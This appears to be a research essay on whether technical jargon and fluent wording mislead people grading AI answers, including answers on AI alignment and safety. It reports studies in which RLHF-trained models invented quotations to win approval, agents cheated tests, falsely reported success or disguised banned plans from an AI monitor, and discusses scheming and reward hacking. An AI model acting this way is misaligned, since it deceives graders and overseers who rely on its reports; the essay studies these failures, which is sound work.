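Because the matched test used everyday questions, it may understate how much jargon helps an answer to a hard question. Raters could follow the plain version and see that it answered the question, so the technical terms added nothing. Anyone puzzled by "adipocyte lipolysis" could also check the plain version, but a grader who scores a single answer to a hard question has no plain version to check.

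Jargon could also lower an answer's grade, because it makes a hard answer even harder to read, and a frustrated grader may mark it down. Testing this would require pairs of answers that differ only in their jargon, on questions the graders can't answer, with some of the answers wrong.

An experiment on translation offers indirect evidence that people judge content less well when the material is hard. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside an AI translation. Some translations were easy to read but left out more of the source, while others kept closer to it. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher. For dense literary and philosophical prose, their ratings showed no reliable difference, even though they could check the source. The experiment didn't vary jargon, and the two kinds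 of text differed in more than difficulty. Still, the results are what one would expect if people reward accuracy only when they can follow the content.

Graders of hard questions also rarely find out afterwards whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser that argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

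Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, so the wrong answer may have seemed attractive before the adviser spoke. The participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates, not paid graders. Still, a grader who never sees an answer key has no more information than those students had, and may keep trusting a fluent model that is regularly wrong.

### Training a model for approval

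*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can make AI answers more misleading. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues compared how people judged the model's output before and after RLHF.

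Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their output more often. The table shows false positive rates on the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

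| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort can't explain the rise, because people used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Greater leniency probably can't explain all of it either. With the reward model trained on ratings of the reading task, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. If about half the model's answers were right, a grader who accepted everything would be wrong only about half the time, so these graders had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

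Wen and colleagues report that the trained model invented quotations and statistics to support its wrong answers, and argued for them more consistently than before training. One grader accepted a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" seemed to prove it. Its programs also became harder to read, so graders relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The account of what went wrong doesn't mention jargon.

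How far these results apply to ordinary RLHF is now in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut passages off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. Using GPT-4o's judgement, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to be right in most cases, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded good. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

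Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated only one of the three set-ups, retraining a model on the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, they again found that the reward rose and accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer base model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

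Wen and colleagues stand by their interpretation. They replied that training software often truncates text, and that they deliberately kept the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The paper mentioned neither feature, and the critics consider both to be bugs. The critics accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

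The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections don't undermine what it measured about graders. People with three minutes and the passage in front of them accepted more of the wrong answers after the model had this training. The flawed set-up is even informative about graders who can't check what they read, because a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a layperson marking a technical answer. Training against that reward model produced arguments that also persuaded people who could have looked the answer up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

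### Density, references and promising ideas

Graders may also take the bulk of an answer as a sign of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators assess four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The evaluators tended to give better marks to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant or even real. They also conflated separate criteria, for example by judging an answer's correctness by its depth. In the last round, some questions concerned things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed changes the charter had supposedly made, and none of the evaluators objected.

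This is weak evidence. All three evaluators belonged to the research team. Oliveira and colleagues also had no comparison group and did not vary the number of references alone. References, like technical terms, point to knowledge outside the answer. A grader can check a reference more easily than a term, but these evaluators had no consistent way to check references.

Specialists can also be too optimistic about AI-written text, at least when they have to predict how something will turn out. In an earlier study, experts in language technology rated an AI model's research ideas above those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the AI model and 19 from people. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers scored the results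 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, predicted from the idea | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after the work was done | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall, judged from the idea | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after the work was done | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Scores fell significantly further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the larger fall, because reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. However, researchers did spend less time on the AI ideas (an average of 94 hours, against 113).

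Si and colleagues didn't test whether vocabulary had made the AI ideas look better. Reviewers of the finished projects could consider more, including results that didn't exist when the first group scored the ideas, so the first group may have missed weaknesses that no reading of the idea could have revealed. But the specialists' error was specific to the AI-written ideas. General difficulty in predicting research would have affected the human ideas too, and the specialists' predictions of how effective those would be were almost exactly right on average.

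Experts don't always favour the AI's work. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare anonymous literature reviews on topics in their own areas. AI drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that produced a winner. The instructions warned the researchers not to overweight surface fluency or treat a high number of citations as good coverage. No group worked without this warning, so its effect is unknown. The researchers' knowledge of the topics may have mattered more, as may the separate questions they had to answer about coverage, support for claims, structure and suggestions for further research.

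## Grading AI answers to technical safety questions

A technical safety question is about how to make or keep a system safe, and checking the answer takes specialist knowledge. A chemist might ask which acids can share a cabinet with acetone, or a network administrator whether a firewall rule stops a particular attack. An AI developer might ask whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. This is a question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People now ask AI models all these questions, and the answers tend to be full of terms outsiders don't know.

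### Three ways to check an answer

Graders can check some of these answers by proof or test, and others against a reference that the field accepts. For the rest, they have only expert judgement. The same subject can produce all three kinds of question.

| How a grader can check the answer | Computer or laboratory safety | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or test | Does this program ever write outside the memory set aside for it? | Does this training method improve a model's score on a test of honesty? |
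| Agreed reference | May nitric acid stand next to acetone? | What did a particular published experiment find? |
| Expert judgement only | Is this hospital's network secure enough for the attacks it is likely to face? | Does a good score on honesty tests mean that the model will be honest in use? |

A test helps only if it is good and the grader runs it. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students judging programs could run them, but many relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs passed.

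Grading with agreed references also takes more judgement than it seems to. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested language models on Hong Kong's fire safety rules, and experts scored the open-ended answers using references and instructions. Their scores may still be highly subjective, because even the city's Buildings Department can interpret a provision in different ways. The study also used formulas to compare each answer's wording with a reference answer. None of these automatic scores correlated significantly with the experts' ratings of accuracy, but three correlated moderately (0.34 to 0.38) with their ratings of clarity. A grader who checks an answer for phrases from the reference answer could also end up rewarding clarity rather than accuracy.

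An answer may need more than one kind of check. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), ten security experts rated AI-written explanations of intrusion detection rules, which tell a network monitor what traffic to flag. An engineer can test a rule on recorded traffic, but the usefulness of its explanation is a matter of opinion. In one scenario, half the experts gave the explanation 4 or 5 out of 5, and 40% gave it 1 or 2.

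Experts can also disagree because they work in different places. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared security specialists' survey answers with those of language models playing such specialists. The specialists often contradicted one another, reflecting their experience and their organisations. The models mostly gave moderate answers in line with generic best practice. Such an answer may sound right to every expert on a panel but be wrong for the particular organisation that asked, such as a hospital.

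### Why expert judgement leaves room for vocabulary

A grader who overrates an answer because it sounds expert may discover the mistake if somebody tests the answer, but gets no such feedback when only experts can judge it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback were persuaded by a consistently wrong AI adviser at least as often as by a consistently right one.

Alignment's terms are also new, and researchers don't yet agree on their definitions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and notes that other common definitions cover only a model that behaves well in training so as to gain power later. "The tests found no scheming" could therefore be true in the narrow sense and false in the broad one, and a grader who recognises the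 word may not notice which sense the writer means. When experts use a word differently, misuse is harder to identify, so correct-looking vocabulary is weaker evidence of expertise.

Few people can check the answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that alignment has few experts who can give feedback, and that they disagree about which existing research is good. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe Yudkowsky or a fellow researcher, Paul Christiano, and still couldn't tell who was right. This is Goldman's problem of the novice and the two experts, except that many of the novices work in or near the field.

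These conditions give graders a reason to rely on vocabulary, but they don't prove that graders do so.

### When reviewers approve the wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what could happen if such answers came from AI agents doing alignment research. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people show that the next generation is safe. They argue that the plan could lead developers to release a dangerous model even if none of the research agents was scheming.

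1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. On some of these, human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper calls them hard to supervise.
3. Reviewers of such work will miss errors, and agents trained on the reviewers' verdicts will go on making the errors that reviewers miss.
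4. These errors will probably be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. Later experience can't be relied on to correct the mistake, because the first sign of it may be a catastrophe.

Agents would therefore have to do these tasks well at the first attempt, and training them on human approval can't ensure that they will.

The second premise rests mainly on two tasks. One is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. The other is combining many results that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

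Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that scheming is as likely as not beforehand, and that a model passes each paper's test 80% of the time if it isn't scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Ten independent passes would cut the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in that case a scheming model would pass each test 80% of the time too. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

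(0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰), or about 17%.

Adding more papers based on the same theory could never bring it below one in six. A grader might score each of the ten papers correctly and still accept an assessment that is wrong by a factor of more than 100.

The evidence for the third premise is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light. This shows that a whole field can be wrong, but physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues also list errors by recent AI models, including convincing but false proofs. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught all of these errors, and the researchers concede that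 many such errors are currently easy to catch. An error that nobody has noticed can't appear on such a list, so evidence for this premise will always be somewhat indirect. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the premise more directly, since people accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained for approval.

The paper gives five reasons for the fourth premise. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Copies of one model share its blind spots. Agents also produce more research than anyone can read closely, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. All five reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured their combined effect. Mistakes that no human would make might also be easier to spot. In the paper's own example,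 an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. A reviewer could easily learn to look for this mistake.

The fifth premise is strongest for the most powerful models. Developers do learn from failures in weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues say these models often state bad intentions openly in their written reasoning, but doubt that methods tested on them will keep working on models more capable than people. That doubt is reasonable, but developers still get some feedback from weaker models, so the lack of feedback is a matter of degree.

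If technical vocabulary makes reviewers less likely to notice an error, training for approval will favour that vocabulary. Jargon would therefore matter through the third premise, although the argument itself does not involve jargon.

### Judging the process behind an answer

Carlsmith had reached a more hopeful view a year earlier, partly by considering what reviewers can use besides the text. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by professors is accurate. Output-focused evaluation examines the book itself, while process-focused evaluation examines how it was produced, such as who wrote it and what they were trying to do. Most real judgements use both.

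A reviewer often has good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith thinks such evidence is harder to get for an AI, which might be trying to please the reviewer. The reviewer then has to rely more on the output, even where it is hardest to judge. Researchers can also study how a model produces its answers, by observing how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or by examining its internal workings.

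This distinction helps explain why vocabulary misleads graders. Technical terms are part of the output, but graders use them as evidence about the process. An AI model's command of a field's terms shows that its training included the field's writing, but is little evidence of whether the model was trying to be right in this answer.

Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number. Most empirical science needs more interpretation, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it, and people have a fairly good record of judging it. People can evaluate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record there is much weaker.

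On this view, much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which developers could automate first and use to find better ways of evaluating the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. This is a serious objection to any claim that alignment research as a whole is too hard to supervise. It is a weaker objection to the premise about overall safety assessments, because Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence into a judgement of risk is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments that seem clear-cut involve judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for.

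### Choosing problems with measurable outcomes

Researchers in a programme run by the AI company Anthropic took the other approach and chose problems where results can be scored numerically. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the warning by Bowkis and colleagues as one reason. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods to reduce each failure in small open models.

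On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which a group of 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best methods also beat the researchers' best ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat that as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

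In this set-up, sounding expert doesn't raise a proposal's score, because a method that doesn't change the model's behaviour scores low. Some agents still tried to win approval through wording. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a separate AI monitor compared the description with the code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in eight of these the agent tried to disguise a banned plan. One agent planned to imitate a benchmark's format and defend it as "a generic pressure pattern". None of these attempts produced a top-three method. This seems to be a real case of technical phrasing used to hide a defect in safety research, although the phrasing was meant to deceive an AI monitor.

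Grading by benchmark still involves judgement. Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers, and people chose the benchmarks after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged general ability, but scores for following instructions still fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. On its own, the statement that the methods "preserve general capability" therefore gives too favourable an impression. Chen and colleagues also say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

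### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a record of people grading such open-ended work. It contains short philosophical and technical arguments, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics, along with hand-rated critiques of them. Most of these questions have no answer key or accepted method for settling them, so the raters judged whether a critique damages the argument it attacks, which is often possible without knowing who is right. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection based on infinite populations is irrelevant to a version limited to finite ones.

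The dataset has 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques, about half of them written by AI models. Each rating consists of seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it means |
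| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

Under the rules, a dense but rigorous proof can get full marks for clarity, so raters don't penalize an answer just for being difficult. Appeals to authority don't count toward strength. Raters treat text as dead weight if it only seems to say something. An example is a complaint that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any.

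Raters spent about 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique. Even at five minutes each, 1,458 ratings would take more than 120 hours. Except in some early ratings, the raters couldn't see who or what had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a model had. Cooper alone supplied 946 of the ratings, so the dataset largely reflects one careful person's judgement.

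In one example, a position offers a supposed counterexample to the claim that no statement about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it whether or not anyone ought to do anything. Another critique scored between 0.95 and 1 for pointing out that the moral content enters with the premise that all her beliefs are true.

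Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9. It explained that the first premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this was a well-known fallacy. A grader who knows no philosophy would find that explanation hard to fault, since it uses the right terms and describes a fallacy that other arguments do commit. The critique itself, though, is short and has almost no jargon, so it was plausible without technical vocabulary. Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes but typical in kind, because the model reached its verdict without much thought.

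People agreed with each other moderately well. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores, with at least half the weight on the overall score. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139. GPT-5, the best model they tried, differed from Cooper by 0.208. Four people also rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

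Some of that closeness is automatic, because the final average included each rater's own scores. Agreement among a few colleagues with similar interests also doesn't prove that they were right. Even so, nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, which would be surprising if the scores only reflected taste. One of the three that stayed large was over a critique of a plan to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by force if necessary. The critique appealed to people's right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether the plan had already allowed for that objection.

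Most disagreements came from raters reading the same text differently. A vague critique could hint at a good objection without quite making it, and raters had to decide how much credit it deserved. Models sometimes produced a correct point, seemingly by accident, but later text showed they hadn't understood it. Specialists are particularly at risk of being too generous because they can fill a gap in an explanation from memory and give the writer credit for it. Cruz and Lombrozo's lay readers instead assumed that an unfamiliar term filled the gap.

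### Pseudo-research written with AI

Online forums receive many submissions with more technical language than substance. In 2025, eggsyntax, a member of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, posted *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The post's warning signs include words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence", often alongside newly invented terms. Many of these projects combine several fields, and AI is among the most common. LessWrong also has a rejection category for posts that seem to come from a "sycophancy trap", in which a model keeps telling the user that the work is important.

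The chatbot's user is the first person to grade its answer, and usually has no training in the field. The post recommends giving the work to a different model with no memory of the project, without saying whose work it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give its verdict. It then recommends stating a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, running the experiment, and only after that approaching other people with the shortest and simplest version of the idea. Restating a claim in plain words can show that it is empty, as it did when John Baez worked through the Bogdanovs' sentences.

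Some of these texts contain errors that any physics student could spot. In the comments on the post, eggsyntax describes work that adds quantities in different units, and gives the mock example of adding the number of seconds since the Big Bang to a "level of meaningness". Other commenters thought the tests were too strict, since good science can begin with observation or explain existing results, as Darwin's did.

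One commenter was deep in such a project when the post appeared. The project closely matched the list of warning signs, and the commenter felt "crushed and humiliated" but carried on. None of the experts they contacted replied. They finally decided to write the work up for peer review, where somebody would have to evaluate it in good faith, and warned that some people with sensible ideas may be put off.

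That warning matters because the list of words comes from one person's experience of bad submissions, with no count of how often the same words appear in good ones. "Emergent" and "recursive" are ordinary terms in computer science. A moderator who rejects posts for containing them relies on vocabulary as uncritically as a reader who is impressed by them. AI involvement is also a poor test, as the post itself says. Trehan's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts by AI models to do research on their own. These led to a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which a conference for AI-written science accepted in 2025. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026 did much more. As models improve, more of the submissions that look like pseudo-research will be sound, and moderators will have to read them to find out which.

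### What other fields suggest about safety answers

No published experiment seems to have varied the vocabulary of answers to technical safety questions while keeping their claims the same. The closest experiment varied how explanations interpreted their evidence. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 explain why messages might be scams. Some explanations cited the warning signs a scam detector had found but played them down, for instance as "routine account verification". On average, people rated these explanations 3.66 for being grounded in evidence, but only 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for how well they supported people's reasoning. An and colleagues call this an illusion of grounding. However, the explanations did cite the evidence, so the higher rating was partly deserved, and the lower ratings suggest that people noticed something wrong.

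Other work suggests that people without expertise struggle to tell good safety advice from bad. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) collected AI answers to questions about such abuse. Participants rated their confidence in following each answer and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers with flaws. However, the study did not ask participants to find errors or vary the answers' wording.

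Any effect of jargon on safety grading therefore has to be inferred from other subjects, and the strength of the inference depends on who is grading and what is wrong with the answer. The inference is fairly strong when lay graders judge circular explanations, because there is no apparent reason for safety to be an exception to Cruz and Lombrozo's findings. It is weak when the answer is complete but false, because Cruz and Lombrozo didn't test false explanations, and technical wording made no significant difference to the errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported.

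The experiments with irrelevant neuroscience suggest that specialists are well protected against empty terms from their own field. But an answer about alignment may draw on machine learning, probability theory and philosophy, and few graders know all three. Terms from one of these fields may impress a specialist in another as easily as the meaningless equation impressed Eriksson's readers.

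## Protocols that make a grader test the content of an answer

A grader who lacks the knowledge to check an answer can try to answer a question about the subject herself, mark the answer's claims one by one against a specialist's list, or have the answer put into plain words before she judges it. These methods direct her attention to what the answer claims, so its vocabulary should influence her mark less than if she only read the answer and scored it.

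### Two answers to one question

A constructed example from AI alignment shows how each protocol works. When developers train a model to score highly with a reward model, it can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. The example question is why a penalty for drifting from the original model limits reward hacking.

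One answer uses the field's terms:

> The KL penalty regularises the policy towards the reference distribution. By constraining divergence from the SFT initialisation, it bounds over-optimisation of the proxy objective and so mitigates reward hacking.

The other uses everyday words:

The reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones people rated. Training pushes the model towards unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty discourages answers that the original model would hardly ever have given, which prevents most of these. It does little against overrated answers that the original model already gives often, such as ones that flatter the user.

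The technical answer uses every term correctly. The policy is the model in training, and both "reference distribution" and "SFT initialisation" refer to the original model. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the proxy objective is the reward model's score, which stands in for what people want. But "over-optimisation of the proxy objective" is another name for reward hacking. The answer therefore amounts to the claim that limiting drift limits reward hacking, which is already a premise of the question.

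A short calculation supports the mechanism that the plain answer gives. Suppose a trick earns one extra point and the penalty strength β is 0.2. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the trick by e^(1/β), which is e⁵, or about 148. A trick that the original model used once in a million answers would then appear about once in 6,700, and one that it used in one answer in ten would appear in 94% of answers. So the penalty keeps a trick rare if the original model rarely used it, but does little to limit a trick that was already common.

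Suppose a hurried grader gives both answers 6 out of 10 because the technical one sounds like it came from someone in the field and the plain one could pass for a layman's guess. (All scores in this example are illustrative.) This grader is somewhat easier to mislead than the readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, who on average preferred a complete explanation in plain words to a circular one in jargon.

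### Answering a question before scoring

In this protocol, the grader reads the answer, responds in writing to a question about how the thing it describes works, and only then scores the answer. In a more demanding version, she writes her own explanation from scratch. Either task can reveal that she understood less than she thought.

Psychologists call one form of that false sense the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated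 their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. The drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate from two of the original studies. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Even graduates overrate their ability to explain topics from their own field.

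A grader checking her own understanding should ask herself how the mechanism works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. A grader who asks herself only whether she understands the drift penalty may likewise settle for knowing its purpose.

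Cruz and Lombrozo tested follow-up questions with 1,026 people in Study 3A. About half read circular explanations and the rest read complete ones. Everyone read one explanation in plain words and one with added jargon. After rating an explanation, they spent at least 30 seconds answering a question whose answer appeared only in the complete version. For the scented candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. They then rated the same explanation again. The table shows the average satisfaction ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published coefficients.

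| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain words | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, jargon added | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain words | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, jargon added | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Among circular explanations, the advantage of jargon shrank from 0.96 points to 0.54. The gaps readers perceived accounted for most of the fall in satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon, which supports the idea that readers had assumed the jargon supplied a missing step.

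The ratings suggest, though, that a follow-up question makes wording matter less without making people much better at recognising a complete explanation. When both explanations contained jargon, complete ones scored 0.68 points above circular ones before the question and 0.70 points above them afterwards, because the question lowered both ratings by about the same amount. When both were in plain words, the gap narrowed from 1.43 points to 1.19. When a complete explanation in plain words was compared with a circular one in jargon, the question helped, widening the gap from 0.47 to 0.65. These comparisons are rough, because different people rated the circular and the complete explanations.

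In Study 3B, which used the more demanding version, 512 participants each read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, and then explained the same four phenomena in their own words. Afterwards, their satisfaction with the jargon explanations had fallen by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones had risen by 0.13. This halved jargon's advantage, from about 1.09 points to 0.54. Participants also saw more gaps in the jargon explanations than before (by 0.54 points), but not in the plain ones. The study included no complete explanations, so it can't show whether explaining the phenomena themselves would also have lowered people's ratings of good explanations.

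Reading jargon had also made people more confident that they could explain the phenomenon to others, and writing removed most of that extra confidence. In Study 4, 421 new people rated the explanations that 374 of the earlier participants had written. Among writers who had read jargon but left it out of their own explanations, expectations before writing had no detectable relation to the ratings they later received (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, the correlation was 0.16, which is still low. This analysis was exploratory. People underestimated the quality of their explanations in every condition, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that readers of jargon would overestimate theirs.

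Neither Study 3A nor Study 3B had a group that only rated the explanations twice. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) shows why such a group matters. In one experiment, some people explained how a device worked while others only copied out a description of a room. The copiers also lowered their ratings of how well they understood the devices, by about half as much as the explainers did. Explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. For example, people who had struggled to explain zippers became less sure that they understood snow. If explaining mainly makes people more cautious, a grader who does it will grade more strictly without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

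General caution can't explain all of Cruz and Lombrozo's results, because it would have lowered the ratings of plain circular explanations, but those ratings rose slightly. Fading memory is another possible explanation in Study 3B, where people wrote explanations before rerating the texts they had read at the start. If some of them had forgotten which texts contained technical terms, the ratings of texts with and without those terms would have moved closer together, as they did.

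Giving a grader more time may not have the same effect as having her write something. Gaviria and Corredor asked students to rate their own understanding of their country's history. For the first ratings, some students were unhurried, while others worked under time pressure with a distracting memory task. The pressure had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. Because the students were judging their own knowledge of history, the result applies only loosely to graders.

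These findings suggest some refinements, which Cruz and Lombrozo did not test. In Study 3A, people saw more gaps after the question even in complete explanations, which contained the answer. A grader should therefore keep the text in front of her and copy out the sentence that answers the question. If she can't find one, the gap is in the answer and not just in her own knowledge. A grader who writes her own explanation should first put the text out of sight. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI model.

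If possible, someone who knows the subject should write the question. When an explanation contained jargon, Cruz and Lombrozo put that jargon in the question, so that people were less likely to answer by repeating it. If no specialist is available, a general question may be enough: by what steps does the cause produce the effect, and when would it fail to?

For the drift penalty, the question could be why a model that stays close to the original would find fewer of the reward model's mistakes to exploit. The technical answer doesn't explain why, and its closest sentence, about "constraining divergence", only restates the question. The first three sentences of the plain answer give the reason. The grader might lower the technical answer to 5 and leave the plain one at 6, although the average drop for circular jargon in Study 3A was smaller (0.23 points on a seven-point scale).

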